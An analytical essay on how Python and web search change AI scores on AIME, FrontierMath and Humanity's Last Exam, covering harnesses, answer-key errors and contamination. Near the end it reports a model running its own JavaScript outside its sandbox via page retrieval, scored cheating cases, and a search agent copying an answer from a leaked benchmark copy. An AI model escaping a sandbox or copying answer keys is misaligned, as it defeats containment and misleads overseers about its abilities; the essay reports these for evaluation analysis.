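OpenAI's no-tools score on AIME 2025 rose from 88.9% with o3 to 94.6% with GPT-5, so the most that tools could add fell from 11.1 points to 5.4. By February 2026, Wizwand listed GPT-5.2 at 100% without specifying whether it used tools. If that is a no-tools score, like GPT-5's on the same list, Python can't raise it.

Epoch AI's results on the OTIS Mock AIME show the same trend without relying on developers' own figures. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* reports that the model scored 91% on the combined 2024 and 2025 exams, compared with 84% for both Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It lists the best score so far as 100%. These scores very likely come from runs without tools, since Epoch AI objects to the use of Python in contests of this kind.

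The results most directly suggest that the best models can now do calculations in text that earlier models couldn't. In 2025, Epoch AI described Grok 4's progress as an ability to carry out longer calculations more reliably, and predicted that later models would solve Problem 15 more often.

A model that scores 100% without tools may still reach that score faster or more cheaply with them, which an accuracy score does not measure. In the gpt-oss results on AIME 2025, medium reasoning effort with tools nearly matched high effort without them. The scores were 91.6% and 92.5% for gpt-oss-120b, and 90.4% and 91.7% for gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b writes an average of more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per AIME problem, while a program for Problem 15 takes a few lines.

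Some of the improvement could also come from memory. The AIME 2025 problems and solutions have been online since February 2025, so models trained later may have seen them, and a model that remembers an answer doesn't need to calculate it. OpenAI says gpt-oss has a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, which is after AIME 2024 but before AIME 2025. On AIME 2024, tools added only 0.8 points for gpt-oss-120b at high effort. The gap may be so small because the model remembered answers, or because that exam had fewer problems suited to enumeration.

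The contest rules also limit the gap. Every AIME problem has a solution that a student can find with pencil and paper, so a model that reasons well enough can always do without code. A small change to Problem 15 would remove that guarantee. If the question asked how many of the 387 million triples have cubes that add up to a prime number, the case analysis wouldn't help and there is no obvious shortcut, but a program could still count them. No contest for students without calculators would include that question, so a model's AIME score doesn't measure how much it would need Python to answer it.

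## Judging FrontierMath scores, where Python is normally available

Epoch AI designed FrontierMath for solvers with a computer, unlike AIME, whose writers assumed that nobody would have one. Published FrontierMath scores therefore normally include the benefit of Python. Developers have published very few no-tools scores to compare them with.

### Epoch AI's standard run

In the standard run, the model gets one problem, a Python tool and a tool for submitting its answer. Epoch AI publishes the full prompt, in which it advises the model to plan first, summarise its findings as it works and check its answer before submitting. The Python tool comes with eight mathematical libraries, including SymPy for algebra, NetworkX for graphs and galois for arithmetic in finite fields.

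The harness allows 1,000,000 tokens per problem, and once a model has used 660,000, it forces the model to submit an answer in its next message. A model that reaches the hard limit without submitting gets no credit. The limit used to be 100,000 tokens. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the organisation raised it on November 13, 2025, because models were exceeding it more and more often.

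The higher token limit had a modest effect on GPT-5's score. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort scored 25% on Tiers 1-3 under the old limit and 29% with ten times as many tokens. The model had exceeded the old limit on only 3% of the problems, so some of the improvement probably came from variation between runs.

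Technical failures can also lower a score. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4 when Epoch AI tested it in July 2025, but API errors occurred on 8 of the 48 problems, and most of those counted as wrong.

The answer format complicates a no-tools run because the grader runs the submitted Python function for up to 30 seconds. The function can return a known number, but the prompt doesn't prohibit it from calculating that number. If an evaluator removed the Python tool and kept this format, a model could still submit a brute-force search for the grader to run, although it wouldn't see the output before submitting. A strict no-tools run would have to require the answer itself rather than a program that produces it.

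A model can also lose points because of the required format, even when its answer is correct. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had no API, so Epoch AI's staff entered every problem into the Gemini app by hand. Some answers were correct but had a missing or faulty Python function. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that the evaluators accepted these answers, which added eight problems, or about 3 points, to the score on Tiers 1-3.

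Epoch AI describes Python as the main thing its harness provides. Our World in Data, which also publishes the scores, warns readers that they reflect mathematical ability with computational tools, not just pen-and-paper reasoning. Developers also report FrontierMath scores with Python. OpenAI's August 2025 table lists its models' AIME and HMMT scores without tools, but its FrontierMath row is labelled "with python tool only". That row gives 26.3% for GPT-5, 15.8% for o3 and 15.4% for o4-mini, all at high reasoning effort. The table has no FrontierMath scores without Python.

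### OpenAI's two scores for o3-mini

The best-known exception is from early 2025, when OpenAI released o3-mini. A chart in the announcement showed that o3-mini, at high reasoning effort and without tools, solved about 9% of FrontierMath problems on a single attempt. OpenAI wrote in the accompanying text that the same model, when prompted to use a Python tool, solved over 32% on the first attempt, including more than 28% of the problems in Tier 3, the hardest tier at the time. OpenAI called these numbers provisional.

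The difference is 23 percentage points. With tools, the model made about a quarter fewer errors, and its odds of a correct answer were almost five times as high. If both runs used the 180 problems then in the set, the unpaired standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Epoch AI then tested the public version of o3-mini (high) in its own harness, also with Python, and the model scored 11%.

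| Run of o3-mini (high), early 2025 | Python | Attempts per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | 1 | about 9% |
| OpenAI | No | 8, at least one correct | 20% |
| OpenAI | Yes | 1 | over 32% |
| Epoch AI | Yes | 1 | 11% |

Both the 32% run and the 11% run had Python, so some other advantage accounts for the 21 points between them. If OpenAI's no-tools run also lacked that advantage, Python may have contributed very little to the 23-point gap. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote that his team did not know what caused the higher score, but he suggested some combination of extreme compute, tool use, the harness and majority voting.

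The choice of problems may explain part of the gap between OpenAI's score of 32% for o3-mini and Epoch AI's 11%. Epoch AI says OpenAI's results came from an edition with 180 problems, while its own test used 290. A score of 32% on 180 problems is about 58 correct answers. If the larger set included all 180 and o3-mini failed all of the other 110, it would still have scored 20% on the 290 problems. The choice of problems could therefore account for at most 12 of the 21 points, and only on this very unfavourable assumption about the newer problems. It would explain none of the gap between OpenAI's own two scores if both runs used the same set.

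Inference compute, the amount of processing the model uses while it answers, is a stronger candidate. Glazer had the reasoning traces from the high-scoring run and described them as extremely long, with an internal dialogue in which the model caught many of its own mistakes and backtracked. He was fairly sure that the public could not get that performance from o3-mini. His comment does not cover the traces from the 9% run. If those were much shorter, some of the 23 points came from longer reasoning, which needs no tools.

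The prompt also changed, since OpenAI specifically prompted the model to use Python. Any run with a tool needs some instructions for it, but OpenAI did not publish the wording. If OpenAI also told the model to check its work, that instruction alone could have raised the score. Epoch AI suspects that OpenAI also had a more powerful harness.

The number of attempts is easier to assess. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay from early 2025 by a former olympiad medallist, cites the 20% that o3-mini reached without tools when it had eight tries at each problem. This is 12 points below OpenAI's 32%, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the 32% is for the first attempt. That seems to rule out eight separate tries, though not quite a harness that generates several answers in the background and submits the most common one. But no method of choosing among the eight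 no-tools answers could have scored more than 20%, because none of the eight was right on the other 80% of problems. So at least 12 of the 23 points must have come from Python, longer reasoning, some other change, or a much larger number of background attempts.

OpenAI may also have tested a different model. A mathematician who contributed problems to FrontierMath commented below the essay that OpenAI had probably reported its best internal version, while Epoch AI tested the public one. Similarly, OpenAI first announced a score of 25% for o3, but the August 2025 table lists 15.8% with Python.

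The results by tier add to the doubt. OpenAI's run solved Tier 3 problems almost as often as the average problem, while Epoch AI found that o3-mini at medium effort did much better on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3. This difference could arise because longer reasoning helps mainly on hard problems, or because the Tier 3 problems in the older set were unusually easy.

The 23-point gap is best read as the combined effect of Python and several undisclosed settings, because the published evidence does not show how many of the points came from Python. Python could account for all 23 if the two OpenAI runs were otherwise identical. It could also account for almost none, since the public model with Python scored only 2 points more in Epoch AI's harness than OpenAI reported without Python.

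### A better-supported pair for GPT-5

GPT-5 scored 13.5% on FrontierMath without tools, according to the software company Runbear, and 26.3% with Python, according to OpenAI. Python thus roughly doubled the score, adding 12.8 points. The unpaired standard error of that difference is about 3.3 points if both runs used 290 problems.

GPT-5's score with Python is more trustworthy than o3-mini's because an independent test produced a similar result. In Epoch AI's harness, GPT-5 at high effort scored 27% on Tiers 1-3. No such test supports the no-tools score, which Runbear's blog reports, probably from one of OpenAI's launch charts, without giving the reasoning effort. If OpenAI used less effort for that run than for the one with Python, the true gap is smaller than 12.8 points.

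With that reservation, 12.8 points is a better guide to the value of Python on FrontierMath in 2025 than the 23 points for o3-mini. The 12.8-point figure also makes it unlikely that Python barely helped o3-mini, although we can't tell from a different model how much it helped.

### What web search can find for a private problem

Epoch AI permits web search on FrontierMath for two reasons. The problems are private, so a search should not turn up the question with its answer, as it can with a public benchmark. Mathematicians also look up papers when they do research, so Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* treats searching as a legitimate part of solving the problems. No problem is supposed to be a pure look-up question, but some require adapting a rather obscure result.

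Search and code can both help with one of the public sample problems, which describes a function without naming it and asks for a related quantity. The solver has to recognise the function as the stack-sorting map, a known procedure for rearranging a sequence, and then needs a formula from a 2020 paper by Colin Defant. Anyone who finds the paper can finish with a straightforward calculation. Deep Think sometimes recalled the formula but attributed it to the wrong source. At other times it calculated the answer for small cases and guessed the general rule, which is much easier with a code interpreter. Epoch AI designs the private problems to resist this kind of guessing, but concedes that models can be good at it.

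A published paper can contain most of the solution to a problem even when the question is private. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. GPT-5.4 Pro appeared to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work, and the problem's author had not known about the preprint. Another contributor believed that a formula behind his problem appeared nowhere in the literature, until a model found it in slides he had written and forgotten. Answers found this way are legitimate under Epoch AI's rules, but they are weaker evidence that the model could have worked out the mathematics alone.

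Tools do not remove the need for knowledge or careful calculation. Deep Think had code and search in the Gemini app, but still did worse on problems that their authors had rated as demanding more background knowledge or precision. The correlations were weak, at −0.22 and −0.24, but these are the demands that search and code should help with most.

### GPT-5 Pro with and without search

The closest thing to a test of search on FrontierMath comes from October 2025, when Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice on the 48 private Tier 4 problems. In the first run, staff entered the problems into the ChatGPT web app, where the model had search and code execution. After GPT-5 Pro became available through OpenAI's API, Epoch AI repeated the test in its standard harness, with Python but no search. The model solved six problems (13%) in each run.

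GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each run and eight different problems overall, so it must have solved four both times, two only in the web app and two only through the API. The paired formula gives a gap of zero with a standard error of √4 / 48, or 4.2 points. The 95% interval runs from about −8 to +8 points, so search could have raised or lowered the number of correct answers by about four.

The problems solved in only one run also don't show that search changed what the model could do, because models solve different problems from run to run even when the set-up stays the same. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 at medium effort 32 times on Tiers 1-3. A single run solved 85 of the 290 problems on average, and two runs together solved 101, so about 16 of the 85 correct answers in one run would be missing from another. Two out of six is a higher proportion, but with so few problems the difference means little.

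The web app also differed from the API in ways other than search. It had a simpler prompt and its own code tool, and OpenAI controls how it manages the model's memory and how long the model reasons. These differences could have hidden a small benefit or harm from search. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of Python, because the model could run code in both settings.

### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

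Comparing ChatGPT agent with GPT-5 also seems to isolate the effect of search. ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI system from July 2025, can browse the web and run code. Runbear reports that it scored 27.4% with all its tools, while OpenAI reports 26.3% for GPT-5 with Python only. The difference is 1.1 points, or about three problems out of 290.

An ablation removes one component and holds the rest fixed. Here the model changed along with the tools, so the result depends heavily on which model serves as the baseline. ChatGPT agent scored 11.6 points higher than o3 with Python (15.8%) and 4.7 points lower than GPT-5 Pro with Python (32.1%). A reader could use these figures to argue that search is very valuable, useless or harmful, because they don't show how ChatGPT agent would have scored without it.

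Repeated runs are more informative. Epoch AI graded 16 runs of ChatGPT agent that OpenAI had done, and counted how many of the 290 problems the system solved at least once as the number of runs grew. The table compares these runs with the GPT-5 runs at medium effort, which had Python and the tenfold token budget.

| Number of runs | Problems solved by GPT-5 with Python | Problems solved by ChatGPT agent with search |
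|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 80 |
| 2 | 101 | 99 |
| 4 | 114 | 117 |
| 8 | 123 | 130 |
| 16 | 130 | 142 |

GPT-5 scores slightly higher on a single run, but ChatGPT agent solves more of the problems at least once over many runs. ChatGPT agent solved 14 problems that no other model had solved in more than a hundred runs, while GPT-5 solved only one such problem in 32 runs. Epoch AI attributes the 14 to web search because ChatGPT agent was the only model in the collection with a search tool.

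That last claim conflicts with Epoch AI's own account of Deep Think, which was in the collection and had search in the Gemini app. But Deep Think had only one run, and it alone solved two of the problems, so the exception barely weakens the explanation and may even support it. A larger weakness is that OpenAI ran ChatGPT agent in its own harness, so a different memory system or longer reasoning could have produced some of the 14.

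The results suggest that search makes some more problems solvable without raising the average score by much. This is plausible if only a few problems depend on finding an obscure paper. To test this, an evaluator would have to run one model many times in the same harness, with and without search. Epoch AI said in October 2025 that it planned to experiment with adding search to its harness, but the prompt it published with the June 2026 version still offers only Python and the tool for submitting answers.

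### The 2026 correction and current scores

All the FrontierMath scores above come from editions that later turned out to have many errors. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected edition of June 12 fixed or removed 42% of the original 350 problems, including 19 of the 50 in Tier 4.

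Wrong answer keys make a tool gap look smaller than it is. If the key is wrong, a model that finds the right answer with Python gets no more credit than one that fails without it. Suppose that a share e of the keys is wrong, that no model ever matches a wrong key, and that tools help equally on the sound and the faulty problems. Then

measured gap = (1 − e) × true gap

With a third of the answer keys wrong, GPT-5's gap of 12.8 points would correspond to about 19 points on a set without errors. This correction is rough because some of the errors were in the wording of the problem rather than the answer key. One public problem had such a misprint, and the grader marked several models wrong even though they had correctly solved the problem as printed.

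Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the correction raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar. We therefore cannot subtract a score on one edition from a score on the other. For example, GPT-5 Pro scored 13% on the old Tier 4, but Epoch AI's page on GPT-5 lists a score of 22% on the new Tier 4 for the standard model, which uses less compute.

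| Model | Date | Tier 4 edition | How the model ran | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | Old | API with Python; also web app with code and search | 13% in each |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | January 2026 | Old | By hand on the ChatGPT website | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | First half of 2026 | Old | Not specified | 38% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Corrected | Not specified | 97.6% |

The rows differ in tools as well as in edition. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that GPT-5.2 Pro ran on the website because its API requests kept timing out. The model probably had web search there, as GPT-5 Pro did in the web app, but models in the standard harness do not.

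Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest scores when the corrected edition came out. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra overtook it in September. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI gave Astra's Tier 4 score as 97.6%, and OpenAI cites 98%. Both figures match 40 correct answers on the 41 private problems. Epoch AI has since listed a best score of 100%, so Tier 4 is saturated for models with tools.

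There appears to be no published no-tools score on FrontierMath from 2026, for Astra or any other model. Astra's tool gap on Tier 4 could therefore be close to zero or close to 98 points. Its near-maximum score with tools doesn't show whether it can do nearly all of this mathematics in text or depends on Python for most of it. On AIME, by contrast, models score near the maximum without tools, so Python can add very little. Only Epoch AI has the complete private set, so an outside researcher with access to Astra could not run the no-tools test on it.

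## Reading Humanity's Last Exam scores with search and code

Developers publish scores with and without tools far more often for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) than for FrontierMath. In 2026, tools typically added 5 to 18 points to HLE scores. It is hard to tell how much of that gain came from mathematics, because 59% of the questions are about other subjects. Code's share of the gain is also hard to isolate, because developers usually turn on web search and code together.

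### Paired scores since 2025

All the scores in the table are the developers' own.

| Model | Date | Tools listed with the score | Without → with tools | Tool gap (points) | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | April 2025 | Browsing and Python | 14.3% → 17.7% | 3.4 | 4% |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | Browsing and Python | 20.3% → 24.9% | 4.6 | 6% |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 | First half of 2026 | Unspecified | 39.8% → 52.1% | 12.3 | 20% |
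| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Unspecified | 41.4% → 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Unspecified | 40.0% → 53.0% | 13.0 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (probably) | May 2026 | Unspecified | 49.8% → 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | Search, page retrieval and code | 56.8% → 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Unspecified | 59.0% → 64.5% | 5.5 | 13% |
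| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Unspecified | 44.4% → 51.4% | 7.0 | 13% |
| DiffusionGemma 26B A4B | By October 2026 | Search | 11.0% → 11.9% | 0.9 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | July 2026 | Unspecified | 37.8% → 51.5% | 13.7 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | August 2026 | Unspecified | 42.7% → 60.0% | 17.3 | 30% |

Some of these figures are better documented than others. The Mythos Preview pair comes directly from its system card, where Anthropic describes HLE as a 2,500-question benchmark and does not mention a subset. The pairs for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web summary of that card. The summary lists Opus 4.6 at 53.1% with tools, but Anthropic had already lowered that score to 53.0% after finding three more cases of cheating. The o3 and o4-mini figures are the ones usually quoted from OpenAI's launch charts.

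The pairs of scores for GPT-5.5, DiffusionGemma, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and the model Anthropic launched on May 28, 2026 come from two LLM Reference leaderboards, *HLE With Tools* and *HLE No Tools*. The May 28 model was probably Opus 4.8, since Opus 4.7 came out in April and Anthropic was already comparing Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 in June. The Mythos 5 pair has the weakest source, a list that a Hacker News commenter copied from Anthropic's *System Card*.

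### Whether the gap is shrinking

Anthropic's models provide the best evidence that the gain from tools is shrinking. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the score without tools rose 9.8 points and the score with tools rose only 4.9, so the gap fell from 13.0 points to 8.1. Between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, it fell from 7.9 to 5.5. Having fewer errors left to fix can't fully explain either drop, because tools also eliminated a smaller share of those errors.

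The drop between the two Mythos models could easily be due to chance. On 2,500 questions, the unpaired formula gives each gap a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the difference between two gaps has a standard error of about 2 points. The Opus drop is 2.5 times that standard error, but the Mythos drop is only 1.2 times. The set-up may also have changed. Mythos Preview had memory compaction in its run with tools, but Anthropic did not use compaction when it tested Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. If Mythos 5 already ran without it, that could have lowered its score with tools.

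The gap between OpenAI's scores with and without tools grew from 4.6 points for o3 to 12.3 for GPT-5.4, while the no-tools score almost doubled. A search helps only if the model enters a useful query, so a better model may gain more from the same tools. OpenAI may also have given the later models better tools. In 2025, it warned that its browsing results might not be exactly reproducible through its API, because ChatGPT and the API used different search back ends. The gap's later fall to 10.8 points for GPT-5.5 is too small to interpret.

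DeepSeek released its two models about two weeks apart, and the one that scored higher without tools also gained 3.6 points more from using them. This difference is 1.8 standard errors, so it is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that stronger models gain less from tools.

Across developers, the gap is smallest for the weakest models, largest for models that score around 40% without tools, and smaller again from about 50% upwards. Tools may help most on questions that a model can almost answer, which would explain this pattern. But every model in the table that scores above 45% without tools is Anthropic's, so the decline at the top could be due to Anthropic's models or its harness. The gaps also differ widely among models with similar no-tools scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 score within two points of each other without tools, but tools add 7.0 points for one and 17.3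 for the other.

Reasoning effort can affect scores as much as tools do. The technology site All Things How lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 43.0% on HLE with low effort, 55.4% with the second-highest setting and 54.7% with the highest, but doesn't specify whether the model had tools. The 12.4-point range is larger than most of the gaps in the table, so a developer who used different effort settings for the runs with and without tools could easily double a gap or eliminate it.

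### The newest scores

Recent models have scored much higher with tools, but many of the scores have no published counterpart without them. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* product page listed these scores with tools:

- Claude Fable 5.2: 74.2%
- Claude Opus 5.5: 67.7%
- Claude Fable 5.1: 65.6%
- GPT-6 Astra: 57.2%

The page has no HLE score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Moonshot AI reports 70.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 56.0% for Kimi K3, both with tools and at maximum effort. According to LLM Reference, K3.1 Pro's score covers all 2,500 questions. Meta also used the full set for Muse Spark 1.1, which scored 62.1% with a browser and a command line.

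None of these scores shows how much the tools helped. If Fable 5.2 does at least as well without tools as Mythos 5 did, tools raise its score by at most 15.2 points, but that gain could still be larger or smaller than Mythos 5's. For Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic did run the exam both with and without tools, and published the results as charts of accuracy against cost at several effort levels.

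For its new scores, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 with safeguards that can block or limit answers in risky areas of biology and cybersecurity. HLE includes biology questions, so a change in the safeguards could change a model's total score even if its tools and mathematical ability stayed the same.

Leaderboards can mix scores obtained with and without tools, which makes them unreliable for filling in a missing score. There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam* page ranks Kimi K2.6 first at 54.0%, ahead of Opus 4.7 at 46.9% and GPT-5.5 at 41.4%. The GPT-5.5 score is without tools, but the Kimi score probably includes them, since the later Kimi K3 scored only 56.0% with tools. The page also lists both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 Heavy at 44.4%. Gemini's score is without tools, and the page does not specify which tools, if any, Grok used.

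Opus 4.7's score is 46.9% on this page and 54.7% on All Things How. The 7.8-point gap could plausibly come from tools, but neither site confirms that one run had tools and the other did not.

### What the total says about mathematics

Mathematics makes up 41% of HLE, so on the full exam

total gap = 0.41 × mathematics gap + 0.59 × gap on other subjects

Mythos Preview's gap of 7.9 points could mean that tools added nothing in mathematics and 13.4 points elsewhere, or 19.3 points in mathematics and nothing elsewhere. The table gives only total scores across subjects, so it can't narrow this range.

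The developers could narrow it without running the exam again, because they have already graded the answers from both runs. For a model scoring near 50%, the gap between the two runs on the 1,025 mathematics questions would have an unpaired standard error of about 2.2 points, small enough to distinguish a gap of zero from one of 10 points.

Results from other benchmarks are only a rough guide to how much tools help on HLE's mathematics questions. Anthropic ran Opus 5 with and without tools on ArXivMath, MathArena's set of questions from recent research papers. On the 49 questions from June 2026, tools raised its score from 90.8% to 91.3%, or one more correct answer out of 196 (four attempts per question). Anthropic reports a larger gain for Claude Mythos 5.1, from 91.33% to 93.88%, or five more correct answers. Both models scored above 90% without tools, so tools could have added less than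 10 points. These small gains therefore don't show that tools would add little on HLE, where the models may make many more errors in mathematics.

Code can also raise the total score on questions that don't involve calculation. About one HLE question in seven requires an image, and a model with Python may be able to crop, enlarge or measure it. On a test of figures from biology papers, Python raised Mythos Preview's score from 79.7% to 89.0%. On Chartography, which tests reading of specialised charts, Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% without tools and 86.2% with a code environment and an image-cropping tool. Anthropic does not specify whether its HLE harness let models open the images in code. If it did, part of the gap on HLE may come from reading diagrams more accurately.

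The tools also overlap. Anthropic's harness offered web search, page retrieval, code execution and "programmatic tool calling", in which the model writes a program that calls the other tools. A model could use it to run twenty searches and keep only the results that mention a particular theorem. Code would then make it practical to find the theorem by searching, and a total score can't show how much each tool contributed.

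Even page retrieval can let a model run code. In internal testing, Anthropic found that a model allowed to request any web address could send its own JavaScript through public websites and run it outside the sandbox. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic therefore limited retrieval to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, for example in search results.

### OpenAI's early claim about subjects

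In February 2025, OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that browses the web and writes reports. McKenna (2025), in *OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that the agent scored 26.6%, compared with roughly 9% for OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI said at launch that the largest gains were in chemistry, humanities and social sciences, and mathematics.

This comparison changed the model as well as the tools, so it doesn't show how much search and code alone help with mathematics. Deep research ran on o3, a stronger reasoning model than o1. The agent could also work on a task for 5 to 30 minutes, so it may have had far more time to reason than o1 did.

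Deep research scored 17.6 points higher than o1, and o3 later scored 20.3% without tools. If o3 would have had the same no-tools score when deep research was tested, about 11 of those points came from replacing o1 with o3, and only about 6 from the tools and everything else in the agent. This rough estimate is uncertain because the exam still had more than 3,000 questions in February 2025, and the version of o3 inside deep research may have differed from the one OpenAI released in April.

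The same problem affects the ranking of subjects. A better reasoning model would probably do better in mathematics even without tools, so OpenAI's statement doesn't show that tools caused the gain there. Testing that would require o3's scores by subject, with and without tools.

Google's more recent agent, Deep Research Max, poses a similar problem. In an April 2026 preview, it scored 54.6% on the full exam with web search. It appears to run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its score is 10.2 points higher than that model's score without tools. Ordinary tools raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 7.0 points, so the remaining 3.2 could come from the agent's harness or from a longer search.

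### Full-exam and text-only scores

Some developers test only the questions without images. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports that its M3.1 Flash model scores 43.4% without tools on the 2,158 text-only questions. GPT-5.5 scores 41.4% without tools, but that may be on the full exam. If it is, and M3.1 Flash would have failed every image question, M3.1 Flash's comparable score would be 37.5%, below GPT-5.5's.

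The subset affects the gap as well. The text questions make up 86.3% of the exam, so

full-exam gap = 0.863 × text-only gap + 0.137 × image-question gap

DeepSeek may have left out the image questions for its text-only model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813. If so, including those questions and counting them as wrong in both runs would reduce the model's gap from 17.3 points to 14.9. This would still be the largest gap in the table, so the choice of questions cannot account for DeepSeek's lead over models tested on the full exam.

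Comparing the text-only score from one run with the full-exam score from the other would be a more serious mistake. Suppose a model scores 45% on the text questions and 25% on the image questions, with or without tools. Its full-exam score is 42.3%, so the comparison would show a gap of 2.7 points even though the tools had no effect. Even using the text-only score for both runs does not isolate the mathematics gap, because that subset also contains other subjects.

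### Errors in the answer key

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes every question as having a known, unambiguous and easily verifiable solution. This is hard to guarantee for questions that few people can answer. Epoch AI fixed or removed 42% of the problems in the original FrontierMath. Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the 71 problem statements in CritPt, a test of research-level physics, because they were ambiguous, incomplete or misprinted. Expert authorship is therefore not enough to prevent errors, though these figures don't measure the error rate in HLE.

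The organisers kept only questions that frontier models had failed, which could also have concentrated errors. If the answer key was wrong, a model that found the right answer counted as having failed, so the question stayed in. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions had wrong keys and that the models solved 60% of the other 950. The screening would leave 380 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, raising the error rate from 5% to about 12% before human reviewers saw the questions. The error rate would rise whenever models solve some of the sound questions and don't reproduce the errors.

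Recent scores put a rough upper limit on how many answers in the key are wrong. Fable 5.2 failed 25.8% of the exam, or about 645 questions if Anthropic used the full set. No more than about a quarter of the key can therefore be wrong, unless the model reproduced some of the wrong answers, for instance by finding a leaked copy of the key. The limit for a single subject is much looser, because all 645 failures could be in mathematics, where they would make up 63% of the questions.

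As with FrontierMath, wrong answer keys can make the tool gap look too small. If 10% of the keys were wrong and tools helped equally on all questions, Mythos Preview's gap would rise from 7.9 points to 8.8 on a corrected exam. Its error reduction would rise from 18% to about 24%, because the questions with wrong keys currently count as errors that no tool could remove.

The no-tools score can also be too high when the answer key is wrong. A contributor might have counted a set of objects by hand and missed a case. A model without tools could miss the same case and get credit, then lose that credit when it uses a code interpreter to count correctly. This seems most likely in mathematics and other subjects that involve exact calculation.

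Search can have the opposite effect. If a contributor took an incorrect melting point or historical date from an unreliable source, a model that would have answered correctly from memory can raise its score by finding the same source and repeating the error. Such errors are more likely in chemistry, history and other subjects where contributors look facts up, so wrong answer keys could make tools look less useful in mathematics and more useful elsewhere.

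## Checking whether web search found the answer key

HLE's questions and answers have been online since early 2025, so a model with web search can find the answers during the test, which is called search-time contamination. A copied answer raises the tool gap just as much as one the model worked out. Evaluators can't tell the two apart from the score alone, so they have to check the pages the model retrieved.

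### What a search can return

Suppose that a benchmark asks how many different trees (connected graphs without cycles) have 20 vertices. A search could return any of these:

- a general theorem, such as Pólya's counting method, which the model still has to apply to trees
- a paper or table that settles the question, such as the OEIS entry that gives the number as 823,065
- a discussion of the benchmark question, such as a forum thread where people compare models' answers to it
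- a copy of the benchmark with its answer key

When the rules allow web search, a model may look up a theorem but may not copy from the answer key. For the cases in between, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, offered a useful test in late 2025. It defines solution contamination as the use of information that goes beyond what the evaluators intended and what would be available in the real situation behind the task. A mathematician who needs the number of trees can look it up in the OEIS, so a model may do the same. Online threads about a benchmark problem count as contamination, because a mathematician working on a new research problem would have no such thread to find.

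Evaluators disagree mainly about whether a model may use a paper that answers the question. Epoch AI allows this on its private FrontierMath problems, while MathArena withholds tools on questions it takes from recent papers. Researchers also define contamination differently. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) counts only clues that derive from the test itself, which excludes any paper older than the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also counts the article a question is based on.

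Either rule can be reasonable, depending on whether the evaluator wants to measure skill at finding published mathematics. On HLE, if a paper settles a question, the question may also have broken the exam's rule against searchable questions. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), the organisers also wanted to exclude questions that were already online.

ArXivMath takes its questions from the abstracts of recent papers. Claude Mythos 5.1 gave five more correct answers on this test with tools than without. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for the model does not name the tools used or mention any blocked sources. If the tools included search, the five extra answers could have come from the abstracts.

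### Perplexity's agents on Humanity's Last Exam

Han and his co-authors work at Scale AI, one of the organisations behind HLE. In May and June 2025, they ran three of Perplexity's search agents on HLE and logged every source the agents retrieved. They marked a question as contaminated if any source was a copy of HLE on Hugging Face.

| Agent | Questions with a usable result | Questions where a copy turned up | Share |
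|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 2,500 | 84 | 3.36% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 2,497 | 86 | 3.44% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 2,379 | 80 | 3.36% |

The official dataset on Hugging Face requires users to request access, but other users had uploaded open copies. In one example, Sonar Deep Research calculated an answer, found a different one in a copy and submitted that instead.

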